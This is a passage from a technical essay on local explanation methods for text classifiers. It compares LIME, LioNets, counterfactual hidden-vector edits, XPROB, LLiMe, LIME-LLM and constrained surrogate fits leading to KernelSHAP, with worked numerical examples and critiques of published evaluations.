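If the classifier followed this formula for all values of the factors, the weights would be +0.8 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad", the same as in the fit without the empty text. The samples in this neighbourhood never come near the empty text. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, about 95% of the factors lie between 0.8 and 1.2. But a real network may not follow the formula. If its score is flat near the original text and drops only when a word is almost gone, the word gets a small weight even though deleting it would change the prediction.

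Yang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. They masked the highest-scoring words and counted how many labels changed. The better of their two versions changed 5.4% of the labels by masking one word, 23.0% with five and 39.6% with fifteen, more than LIME or a gradient baseline. LIME had the same budget of 1,000 classifier runs, a fifth of its default, so sampling noise may explain part of its deficit. The test depends on finding words that support the predicted class, but the gradient baseline used the L2 norm, which discards the sign and so can't separate these words from those that oppose it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the fitted surrogate is better than plain gradient × input, which takes much less computation.

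Yang and colleagues also prove that their weights minimise infidelity, the squared error of the linear approximation over the chosen perturbations. Any least-squares surrogate therefore minimises infidelity on its own neighbourhood.

### The last hidden layer

At the last hidden layer, a linear surrogate is exact but adds no information. The classifier computes its logits from the last-layer vector h as Wh + b, where W is the matrix of output weights. Fitting a surrogate to one class's logit on the coordinates of h therefore recovers that class's row of W, which anyone with access to the classifier could read directly. For BERT's 768 coordinates, 769 variants are enough as long as they don't all lie in one hyperplane. The fit has an R² of 1 and the same weights for every text.

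With two classes, fitting the surrogate to probabilities instead of logits changes the size of its weights but not their proportions. The slope of the probability p along h is p(1 − p)·w, where w is the difference between the two rows of W. Under small Gaussian noise, the surrogate's weights are therefore about 0.25·w for a text with p = 0.5 and about 0.01·w for one with p = 0.99.

These weights don't correspond to individual words, because each coordinate of h mixes information from the whole text. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) shows the same problem in a more flexible surrogate. It uses genetic programming, a search that evolves formulas by trial and selection, to classify texts from the embeddings of ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model. The resulting formulas are short enough to read, but their variables are embedding coordinates, so they don't show which words mattered. They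 also describe a whole dataset rather than the neighborhood of one text.

### LioNets: decoding the last layer back into words

*LioNets* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2019) uses a decoder to get from the last hidden layer back to words, as the autoencoder methods do, but its encoder is the classifier itself.

1. Its developer trains the classifier, freezes every layer up to the last hidden one, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from that layer's vectors.
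2. The program computes the last-layer vector of the text being explained and makes altered copies of it.
3. It decodes the copies into word features and runs the whole classifier on them.
4. It fits a ridge regression that predicts the classifier's scores from the decoded words.

In this first version, the program changed one coordinate at a time, multiplying it by 0, 1/4, 1/2, 2 or 4. Mollas and colleagues illustrated the results with one YouTube comment and one text message. In both, LioNets and LIME assigned a word to opposite classes, and deleting the word showed that LioNets' assignment was correct. The effects were tiny, though. Deleting "are" from the comment lowered the probability of hate speech from 0.00208 to 0.00197.

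For the comment, the LioNets paper also reports how far the variants were from the original. LIME's variants were 0.40 away in the input space and 0.94 away in the hidden layer. LioNets' variants were 0.22 away in the hidden layer and 0.76 away after decoding. The paper counts closeness in the hidden layer as an advantage. But the classifier scores the decoded text, and if the decoder makes errors, that text produces a different hidden vector from the one that was decoded.

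A revised version by the same researchers, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), makes three variants per coordinate by adding weak, normal and strong Gaussian noise. It makes any further variants by adding weak noise to random sets of coordinates. The published algorithm draws both the noise and the sets of coordinates at random, so LioNets, like LIME, repeats an explanation exactly only with a fixed random seed. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the process is deterministic and that LioNets always gives the same explanation for the same input. The fixed multipliers of 2019 were deterministic, but the researchers abandoned them because they produced a "strange neighbourhood distribution".

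They tested the revised method on spam text messages and on a set of 996 online comments, 433 of them hate speech. Each classifier's last hidden layer had 500 coordinates. Their main measure, Altruist, counts a word's weight as untruthful if changing the word does not affect the classifier's output in the way the weight implies. The shares of untruthful weights on test texts were as follows.

| Method | Spam | Hate speech |
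|---|---|---|
| LIME | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| LioNets | 36.3% | 46.7% |
| LioNets plus single-word deletions | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Gradient × input | 28.9% | not tested |

LioNets alone did worse than LIME on both datasets. Mollas and colleagues found that its decoded variants often added related words but never completely removed some of the original ones, so the surrogate couldn't measure what those words contributed. They then added one variant for each word in the text, with only that word deleted. On hate speech, this small addition reduced the share of untruthful weights by 19 percentage points. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from deleting words, which the hidden-layer neighbourhood was meant to improve on. On spam, gradient × input did better than all the surrogates and needed no decoder.

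On spam, the surrogate's mean absolute error was 0.0002 for LioNets and 0.0130 for LIME. The lower error is weak evidence of a better explanation, because if the classifier gives all the decoded variants nearly the same score, even a surrogate that ignores every word will have a small error.

The decoder's task is also harder than an ordinary autoencoder's, because a classifier can discard whatever does not help it separate the classes. Mollas and colleagues argue for sampling in the hidden layer using the example of a small network in which two inputs lay 0.38 apart but had almost identical hidden vectors. When the goal is to explain words, the same example counts against sampling there, because a decoder can hardly distinguish the two inputs, and a user would want to know that the classifier ignores the difference between them. In one output, the spam decoder kept nine of a message's 13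 words but replaced "each", "even", "never" and "reason" with "for", "it", "the" and "you". Mollas and colleagues had not yet tried the method on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

### Changing one attribute in the hidden vector

Decoding is unnecessary if the question is about an attribute of the text instead of its words. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change an attribute, such as the gender of the person described, directly in BERT's last-layer vector and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. The method requires texts labelled with the attribute.

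1. Across these texts, the program finds the directions in which the vectors vary together with the attribute. An attribute with two values has one such direction.
2. It splits the text's vector into a part x∥ along these directions and a remainder x⊥. No linear model can predict the attribute from x⊥ better than by always giving the same answer.
3. For each value of the attribute, it fits a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥, using only texts with that value.
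4. It keeps x⊥ and replaces x∥ with the regression's prediction for the new value.

Suppose vectors have two coordinates and only the first varies with gender. The regression predicts that the first coordinate is 2 plus half the second for texts about women, and −2 plus half the second for texts about men. A text about a woman at (3, 1) then has the male counterpart (−1.5, 1). If the classifier's log-odds are 0.2 times the first coordinate plus the second, they fall from 1.6 to 0.7, and the probability falls from 83% to 67%. A small part of this fall is unrelated to gender, because the regression for women predicts a first coordinate of 2.5 rather than 3 and the method discards the difference.

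This procedure fits a regression to describe how the vectors of real texts vary. The regression is not a surrogate, because the classifier itself scores the result. The procedure uses no neighbourhood, and it outputs a change in the prediction instead of a list of weights. Because the last layer is linear, the classifier's response to a given change in the vector is simple to calculate. The difficult part is finding the change that corresponds to the attribute.

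Lemberger and Saillenfest checked their vectors against edited texts. Their synthetic dataset has 40,000 sentences, each expressing one of five moods, and a program can change the gender or race of the person in each sentence. They trained one classifier on data in which mood was independent of gender, and another on data in which 80% of the joyful sentences but 20% of the others were about women. They did the same for race. The table shows how much the predicted probabilities changed on average, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

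| Attribute and training data | Edited text | Changed vector | Same predicted mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 | 83% |
| Gender, biased | 0.225 | 0.280 | 72% |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 | 83% |
| Race, biased | 0.192 | 0.211 | 74% |

The estimates were roughly right on average for the biased classifiers, but for the balanced ones, editing the text had about ten times as large an effect as changing the vector. This may be because an edit also changes incidental wording that the classifier responds to, such as a particular name. If so, the vector method would be closer to the effect of gender in general, but would miss much of the effect of rewriting the sentence.

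Lemberger and Saillenfest also report that estimated and actual effects on individual sentences correlate strongly in the biased case, with a coefficient above 0.75 for 66% of the sentences in the gender test. They left out the rest, for which predictions from the changed vector and the edited text differed most, so the correlation overstates how well the method works on an arbitrary sentence.

The realistic test used restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one aspect of the experience. A classifier predicted each review's rating, from one to five stars. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by the following numbers of stars.

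| Aspect | Edited text | Changed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The method ranked food first and noise last by effect, matching the results from the edited texts, but it overestimated the effect of service by almost half. Reviewers who praise the service probably tend to praise the food too, so the direction the method finds for service may include some of the effect of food.

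Its estimates for single reviews were much less accurate. Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the estimated and actual shifts in the five rating probabilities by cosine distance, which ignores the size of a shift. The distance was 0.86 or 0.87, depending on how they treated reviews that don't mention the aspect, and random guesses scored 1.00. A simple alternative, substituting another real review with the desired labels, scored 0.83. The better version of the changed vectors had a smaller error in the size of the shift, 0.41 compared with 0.49 for the substituted reviews.

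The method is therefore better suited to finding patterns across many texts than to explaining one prediction. On about 98,000 biographies labelled with 28 occupations, Lemberger and Saillenfest looked for errors that disappeared when they changed the gender in the vector. Of the men's biographies that the classifier correctly labelled "interior designer" after the change, it had originally labelled 38% "architect". Of the women's biographies that it correctly labelled "surgeon" after the change, it had originally labelled 11% "physician". The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of confused occupations that an earlier study had found by swapping gendered words in the text. Those swaps are an imperfect standard, because they leave other clues to gender in the text.

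## Variants made by editing and by language models

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and decoding variants from a vector requires a generator that nobody can inspect. Some methods avoid both problems by replacing words directly in the text. *Explaining a Black Box Without a Black Box* similarly divides methods that search for counterfactuals into transparent ones, which add, remove or replace words, and opaque ones, which use a latent space. XPROB chooses its edits by counting word sequences in real texts. LLiMe and LIME-LLM use a large language model to write more fluent variants, but this again relies on an opaque generator.

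### XPROB: editing real texts by word counts

Cai and colleagues built XPROB as a transparent replacement for the generator in XPROA. XPROB starts from real texts with the opposite label and edits them one word at a time to make them more like the text being explained.

1. From a collection of 20,000 real texts, the program takes the 80 nearest ones with the opposite label. It measures distance by comparing TF-IDF vectors, so nearby texts share many words, especially rare ones. These are the prototypes.
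2. It pairs each word of the original text with each prototype that lacks it and looks for the best place to put the word. The word can go between two others or replace a run of consecutive words.
3. It adds the edited texts to the neighbourhood and uses them as the prototypes for the next round.
4. It stops when it has 400 texts or when no more edits are possible.
5. It runs the classifier on the texts and fits a linear surrogate to the words in them, using proximity weights as LIME does.

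To choose the best place, the program calculates

score = P(word | text before it) · P(word | text after it) / e^(j − i)

where i and j are the positions of the words that end up on either side of the new one. Both probabilities come from counting. If 6,000 texts in the collection contain "was" and 30 contain "was bland", the probability of "bland" after "was" is 0.005. A combination that never occurs gets 1/20,001 instead of zero. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues looked at only one word on each side.

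Suppose the program is to put "bland" into the prototype "the soup was good", and that 40 of the 20,000 texts end with "bland", four begin with it and none contains "bland good". Three of the possible edits score as follows.

| Result | Probability given the word before | Probability given the word after | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the soup was bland" | 0.005 | 0.002 | e² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
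| "the soup was bland good" | 0.005 | 0.00005 | e | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| "bland" | 0.0002 | 0.002 | e⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The divisor makes the program less likely to replace long stretches of text. Without it, the program would too often replace a whole sentence with a single word, because every text has a beginning and an end.

Anyone can check these counts, and the same text and collection always produce the same neighbourhood. But the formula only tests whether the new word fits the words next to it, so the whole sentence can still be nonsense. For "the desserts were very bland", XPROB's variants included "were the very bland: desserts" and "the were very excellent desserts." Using two words on each side would make the variants more natural but allow fewer edits. Cai and colleagues also concede that the program picks the best place for each word without accounting for the effect on later edits.

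### XPROB against XPROA

The comparison used the same Yelp and Amazon reviews as the tests of XPROA, but replaced the random forest with a BERT classifier. The main measure was again the drop in confidence after edits guided by the explanations.

| Dataset and classifier | LIME: drop | XPROA: drop | XPROB: drop | XPROA: seconds | XPROB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, BERT | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
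| Amazon, recurrent network | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Yelp, BERT | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Yelp, recurrent network | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

XPROB matched XPROA in much less time. Its lead over LIME has the same weakness as XPROA's, since LIME cannot suggest words from outside the text. Cai and colleagues also edited words one at a time, most important first, and averaged the drop over all the steps. XPROB's lead over LIME for the recurrent network on Yelp falls from 0.32 to 0.06 by this measure.

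XPROB ties with XPROA even though many of its variants are hardly more grammatical than LIME's fragments, which suggests that fluency contributes less to these results than one might expect. In both methods, the neighbourhoods contain texts from each side of the classifier's boundary and words that are not in the original text.

XPROB's weights also varied less across similar texts. Cai and colleagues reused their short templates and measured how much an adjective's weight varied between the five versions. The standard deviation was 15% of the average weight for XPROB, 25% for LIME and 34% for XPROA. XPROB also gave the neutral nouns the weights closest to zero, averaging 0.02.

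The method needs fewer texts than a generator does. XPROA's generator was trained on 200,000 texts. For the recurrent network on Amazon, the method's average drop was 0.54 with a collection of 5,000 texts, 0.58 with 20,000 and 0.59 with 80,000.

XPROB's weights for outside words need careful interpretation. For the product review "excellent sta for beginning french students", which BERT labelled positive, the most influential outside words were "ridiculous" and "but". Cai and colleagues take "but" as a sign that BERT understands contrasts. However, the variant they cite, "excellent sta for a reference but bad for the beginning french students", also contains "bad". If "but" usually appears with a complaint, the surrogate may give it some of the weight that belongs to the complaint.

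### LLiMe: a language model rewrites the text

In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to write the whole neighbourhood. They object that LIME's fragments may all fall into one class, in which case the surrogate learns little about the decision boundary.

LLiMe prompts a language model to write new sentences instead of deleting words at random. These sentences can use any vocabulary, and the classifier's predictions guide their generation so that the neighbourhood includes every class. As in LIME, the surrogate is a linear model whose features are the words present, but these can include words that are not in the original text. The language model also helps to produce a counterfactual, which LLiMe presents as the set of edits that would most influence the prediction. For example, a user might learn that replacing "bland" with "tasty" makes a review positive.

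*Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the work by the same researchers, reports that the method beat well-known competitors on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's score falls without the most important words, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those words.

When a language model can rewrite a text freely, it is hard to tell which change affected the score. For example, a classifier might give the review "the food was terrible and the waiter ignored us" a 0.1 probability of being positive. The language model rewrites it as "the food was wonderful and the waiter looked after us", which scores 0.9. Suppose the classifier responds only to "terrible" and "wonderful". If every variant were a copy of one of these two sentences, a surrogate with a slight ridge penalty would divide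 the difference of 0.8 equally among the five words that changed. "Terrible" and "ignored" would each get −0.16, and "wonderful", "looked" and "after" would each get +0.16. The fit would be almost perfect, but the explanation would wrongly give weight to "ignored", "looked" and "after".

More varied rewrites reduce the problem but don't necessarily remove it. A language model that makes a review positive tends to change the tone, verbs and adjectives together, because the text has to stay coherent. Random deletion, by contrast, removes "terrible" and keeps "ignored" about as often as the reverse.

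### LIME-LLM: one mask, one text

*LIME-LLM* describes a method that combines masks with language-model writing. It works as follows.

1. The program chooses a mask for each variant and never uses the same mask twice.
2. A language model receives instructions to keep every word marked 1 exactly as it is and to fill the gaps left by the others. It writes only one text for each mask.
3. For half of the variants, the model must fill the gaps so that the predicted label stays the same (neutral infill). For the other half, it must try to change the label (boundary infill).
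4. The program runs the classifier on all the variants and fits a penalised linear surrogate to the masks.

For "the soup was bland", a neutral variant might be "the pasta was bland" and a boundary variant might be "the soup was superb". Language models can fail to change the label when instructed to, because they tend to produce replacements that fit the sentence, such as "poor" for "terrible". The prompt therefore forbids synonyms of important words in boundary variants. A failed attempt does not corrupt the data, since the surrogate uses the classifier's actual score, not the intended label.

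The proximity weight is the average of two cosine similarities between the variant and the original. The first compares their words. The second compares their sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. "The soup was superb" shares three of its four words with the original, so its word similarity is 0.75. If its embedding similarity is 0.65, its proximity weight is 0.70.

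In the researchers' own figures, this mixture does not consistently improve the results, although they say it does. Word overlap alone did better on one of their three datasets, and embeddings alone did better on another. Averaged over all three, the mixture scored 0.635, word overlap 0.629 and embeddings 0.628.

The neighbourhood has only 20 variants, which the language model writes from a single prompt. Explaining 150 texts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours for the same texts. However, 20 variants cannot determine the 23 weights and constant needed for a post with 23 different words, so the result depends partly on the penalty.

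### The test against human rationales

The researchers tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) has about 20,000 social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. CoLA has sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. They used only texts that BERT had classified correctly, and left out normal posts and acceptable sentences.

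The measure was ROC-AUC against human rationales, the words that people mark as reasons for a label. ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5 on average. Comparing rankings with human rationales tests plausibility, although *LIME-LLM* presents the scores as evidence of fidelity.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
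| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing sets of words. Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank input to the text, and needs access to the network.

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, but some of the margins are too small to be reliable with only 50 texts. If the score for a single text typically differs from the mean by 0.25, the mean of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.035. That is about twice the gap of 0.016 between LIME-LLM and Integrated Gradients on SST-2. The results table gives confidence intervals only for LIME, and they cover its random sampling but not the choice of texts. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve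 (PR-AUC), which rewards methods for ranking marked words at the very top, Integrated Gradients did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2 and HateXplain.

It is also unclear how much of the work on the rationales was done by people. According to the main text, two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test texts independently, but according to an appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced rationales for these datasets and two people checked them. If the appendix is right, a Claude model influenced both the explanations and the rationales used to grade them. This overlap can't fully explain LIME-LLM's results, since the method scored 0.682 on SST-2 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the variants. With GPT-4.1, it scored only 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain.

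LLiMe's results are a poor measure of free rewriting in general. The method failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model refused to rewrite toxic text. Its scores are also below 0.5 on all three datasets.

### Why LIME did worse than chance

*LIME-LLM* reports an improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME and attributes LIME's low scores to broken text, on which the classifier gives no useful signal. But an explanation without any signal would score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means it ranked unmarked words above marked ones about three times out of four. Over 30 runs, the confidence interval was only ±0.002. A ranking that is so reliably wrong contains information, and reversing it would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

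Broken text is an unlikely cause for another reason. SHAP also removes words, and it scored slightly above 0.5 on all three datasets.

LIME's default settings could account for the results more simply. According to its documentation, LIME explains class 1 unless the user asks for another class, even if the classifier predicted something else. In HateXplain, class 0 is hate speech, class 1 is normal and class 2 is offensive, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*. An explanation of "normal" gives a slur a negative weight. If the researchers kept the default and ranked the words by signed weight, slurs should therefore appear at the bottom of the list.

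| Dataset | Class 1 | Texts in the test | Expected score | LIME's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive | half positive, half negative | about 0.5 | 0.510 |
| HateXplain | normal | hate speech and offensive | below 0.5 | 0.336 |
| CoLA | acceptable | unacceptable | below 0.5 | 0.255 |

This explanation fits all three scores. On SST-2, the correct rankings for positive sentences and the reversed rankings for negative sentences would roughly cancel out. Only checking the code or rerunning the experiment could confirm this, but no other explanation so far accounts for both the near-chance score and the two reversed scores.

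A second irregularity is the bandwidth, which the researchers report as LIME's default of 0.75. The default for text is 25, while the default for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. If they did set 0.75 for text, a variant missing one of 20 words would have a proximity weight of about 0.003, and one missing two words less than 10⁻¹⁰. The fit would then depend on the original and a few hundred variants missing a single word, and the penalty would severely shrink the fitted weights. This would make the ranking noisier but would not reverse it, because deleting a slur would still lower the score for hate speech.

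Other researchers have found LIME much closer to human rationales on the same dataset. Mathew and colleagues measured a PR-AUC of 0.747 for LIME on a BERT classifier, while the figure in *LIME-LLM* is 0.234. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) used LIME to explain the hate speech predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. It describes a gain of 1.1 points as an increase of 1.4%, which implies a PR-AUC of about 0.8. The classifiers and the selection of posts differ, but this hardly explains a threefold gap. The ranking of the methods is also unsettled. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that removing LIME's top words affected the classifier more than removing Integrated Gradients' top words, and that users rated LIME higher on most questions.

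The published results therefore don't establish that LIME-LLM is better than LIME. A fair test would use both methods to explain the predicted class, run LIME with its actual default bandwidth, and add a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on opinions about which words should matter.

### What a weight means when a word is replaced

LIME-LLM replaces a word with another word instead of just deleting it, and the surrogate has no feature for the replacement. The original word's weight therefore measures its effect relative to its replacements, rather than relative to leaving the word out.

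In the two-word example, the classifier gives "not bad" a score of 0.9 for "positive" and "not" alone 0.4. Suppose it also gives "not terrible" 0.8 and "not good" 0.1. If a program changes only the second word, the weight of "bad" is the original's score minus the average score of the variants.

| What happens to "bad" | Score of the variant | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| deleted | 0.4 | +0.5 |
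| replaced by "terrible" (neutral infill) | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| replaced by "good" (boundary infill) | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| half "terrible", half "good" | 0.45 on average | +0.45 |
| three quarters "terrible", one quarter "good" | 0.625 on average | +0.275 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but with replacement the weight can lie anywhere between +0.1 and +0.8, depending on how often the program prompts for each kind of infill. The equal split in LIME-LLM is a design choice, and no property of the classifier makes it the correct one.

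A weight measured against a replacement can still be useful. "Why is this review positive with 'bad' and not with 'good'?" is a clear question, and +0.8 is the answer. It may be a better question than asking what happens when "bad" is deleted, since people write "not good" but seldom write "not" by itself. But the user has to know what the replacement was. If a list shows only "bad: +0.45", a user would naturally read the number as the effect of including the word rather than leaving it out.

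The two kinds of infill can also distort comparisons between words. LIME-LLM's boundary variants tend to mask words already thought important, such as strong sentiment words. Suppose a classifier gives "a charming and clever film" a score of 0.9 and subtracts 0.4 for each compliment that becomes an insult. The program masks "charming" in a boundary variant, and the language model writes "dull", which lowers the score to 0.5. It masks "clever" in a neutral variant, and the model writes "witty", which leaves the score at 0.9. The surrogate gives "charming" a weight of +0.4 and "clever" a weight of 0, although the classifier treats the two words alike. If the program tends to choose the same words for boundary infill that a person would mark, this distortion will raise the agreement with human rationales.

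XPROB and LLiMe spread the effect differently because their surrogates have features for the new words. When "good" replaces "bland", the fit assigns part of the change to the weight of "good" and the rest to the weight of "bland". The split depends on how often each word appears without the other being swapped in or out.

A program could make LIME-LLM's weights easier to interpret by filling each gap under both instructions, fitting a separate surrogate to each set of variants, and listing the replacements next to the weights. The user would then see that "bad" has a small weight when the replacement is "terrible" and a large one when it is "good". All but the shortest texts would need more than 20 variants.

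## Fitting the surrogate under constraints

Plain least squares is often a poor way to turn the variants' scores into word weights. It gives every word a weight, which makes the list long, and it has no unique solution if there are fewer variants than words or if two words always appear and disappear together.

Developers therefore constrain the fit. A constraint excludes some surrogates, so it cannot improve the match on the neighbourhood. It also changes what the weights mean. In the two-word example, the classifier scores "not bad" 0.9, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and the empty text 0.5, and the unconstrained fit gives "not" a weight of +0.35 and "bad" a weight of +0.05.

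### Limiting the number of words

Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K words to have non-zero weights. In the general objective, this corresponds to the penalty

Ω(g) = 0 if g has at most K non-zero weights, and ∞ otherwise

With K = 1, the surrogate for "not bad" can use only one of the two words. The better choice is "not", with a weight of +0.35 and a constant of 0.3. R² falls only from 0.38 to 0.37, but the explanation no longer includes "bad", even though deleting that word from the full text lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4.

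Finding the best K words means comparing every possible selection, and a text of 50 words has about ten billion selections of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation they call K-Lasso. It relies on the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights:

Σ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

1. The program starts with a penalty λ so large that every weight is zero.
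2. It lowers λ gradually. Words enter the surrogate one at a time, beginning with the one most strongly correlated with the scores.
3. It stops when K words have entered.
4. It discards the lasso's weights and fits the K words again by least squares.

*Least Angle Regression* describes an efficient way to follow this path. The algorithm increases the first word's weight until a second word is as correlated with the unexplained part of the scores as the first. It then changes both weights together until a third word is as correlated as those two, and so on.

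K-Lasso needs its last step because the lasso shrinks the weights it keeps. For uncorrelated features, it reduces the size of each least-squares weight by λ/2, stopping at zero (Zou and Hastie, 2005, *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*). In the two-word example, "not" gets a nonzero weight when λ falls below 0.7, and "bad" does when λ falls below 0.1. At λ = 0.3, "not" has a weight of +0.20, and the final refit restores it to +0.35.

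LIME's software doesn't use K-Lasso by default. According to its documentation, the software adds words greedily if the user asks for six or fewer. For longer lists, including the default of ten, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. Either way, the final fit is a ridge regression.

Limiting the list can also inflate the weights that remain. In LIME's neighbourhood, a variant that contains one word is more likely to contain any other, so the weights of the listed words include part of the effect of the omitted ones. Suppose 20 words in a long review each add 0.03 to the score and the rest have no effect. A surrogate fitted on all the words gives each of the 20 a weight of 0.03. If the program keeps only ten of them and refits at the default bandwidth, each of the ten gets about 0.05.

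### Words that always occur together

In some neighbourhoods, two words always appear together or not at all, as when a language model rewrites "not bad" as a unit. If the score is 0.9 with both words and 0.5 with neither, the pair adds 0.4. Any two weights that sum to 0.4 fit equally well under least squares, so the penalty determines which weights the user sees.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights. This sum is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for an even split but 0.4² = 0.16 if one word gets all the weight, so ridge gives both words the same weight, slightly below +0.2. The lasso's penalty is 0.4 for every split in which neither weight is negative. Zou and Hastie proved both results for identical features in general. They add that when two features are very similar but not identical, the lasso tends to select only one and "does not care which one".

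*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the lasso has a unique solution with probability one if the features are continuously distributed. Masks contain only zeros and ones, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. When two words tie in K-Lasso, the way the software breaks the tie can determine whether "not" gets +0.4 and "bad" is left out, or the reverse.

Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. It can drop words, as the lasso does, but it always gives identical features equal weights. In a worked example from lecture notes by Breheny, both weights are (1 − λ₁)/(2 + λ₂) if the lasso penalty λ₁ is below 1, and both are zero otherwise. The result is more stable, but both words take up space on a short list. An even split also doesn't show that the classifier uses the two words equally, which can only be tested with variants that contain one word without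 the other.

### Fixing the surrogate's value on the original text

An unconstrained surrogate often gives the wrong score for the text it explains. In the two-word example, it gives "not bad" 0.675 instead of 0.9. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves a similar result for LIME on tabular data: even when the classifier is linear, the surrogate's error at the explained point generally stays above zero no matter how many samples the program draws.

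The program can prevent this by requiring g to equal f on the original text. The surrogate then has the form

g(z) = f(x) − (sum of the weights of the deleted words)

For "not bad", this gives +0.5 for "not" and +0.2 for "bad", with a constant of 0.2. The surrogate is now exact on the full text but off by 0.3 on each of the other three versions. The weight of "bad" is four times what it was, because the single-word deletions, which lower the score by 0.5 and 0.8, now raise the weights more.

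A second requirement can also fix the value of g on the empty text. The constant is then 0.5, and the weights must sum to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The weights that best fit the two remaining texts, "not" and "bad", are +0.35 and +0.05 respectively. A user can check that 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.9. However, the surrogate's scores for "not" and "bad" alone are 0.85 and 0.55, both 0.45 too high. R² is −0.24, so always predicting the average score would fit better.

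### From two fixed values to Shapley values

These two weights are also the words' Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the words can be added to an empty text. With two words, this is the average of a word's effect with and without the other.

For longer texts, the constrained fit produces Shapley values only with particular proximity weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found them:

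π(k) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

Here d is the number of words in the text, k is the number a variant keeps, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, so g must match the classifier's output on both. The resulting method is KernelSHAP.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give an explicit solution of the constrained fit, which shows why these weights work. For any proximity weights that depend only on k, it simplifies to

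weight of word j = Δ/d + c · [Σ π(k) · (d − k) · f(z) − Σ π(k) · k · f(z)]

where Δ is the full text's score minus the empty text's. The first sum runs over the variants that keep word j and the second over those that lack it, leaving out the full and empty texts. The factor c is the same for every word. Each word thus starts with an equal share of Δ, and its share grows if variants that contain it score well.

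With Lundberg and Lee's proximity weights, c is 1/(d − 1). Each score in the first sum is multiplied by 1/[k · C(d, k)] and each score in the second by 1/[(d − k) · C(d, k)]. Averaging over all orders gives each variant these same factors. For "not", the formula gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 − 0.1/2 = 0.35.

The table shows the weight of each word when a classifier returns 1 if a long text contains all the required words and 0 otherwise. With two required words, the Shapley values equal the weights of the unconstrained fit, but they differ when there are more than two.

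| Number of words required | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, very large bandwidth | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1 in every row. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that LIME's proximity weights and the Shapley weights produce different attributions for non-linear effects.

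### What the fixed values cost

Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values by arguing that no other additive explanation has all three of these properties. The weights and the constant add up to the classifier's score, features absent from the input get zero weight, and a feature's weight never falls if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's default settings violate the first property, the third or both.

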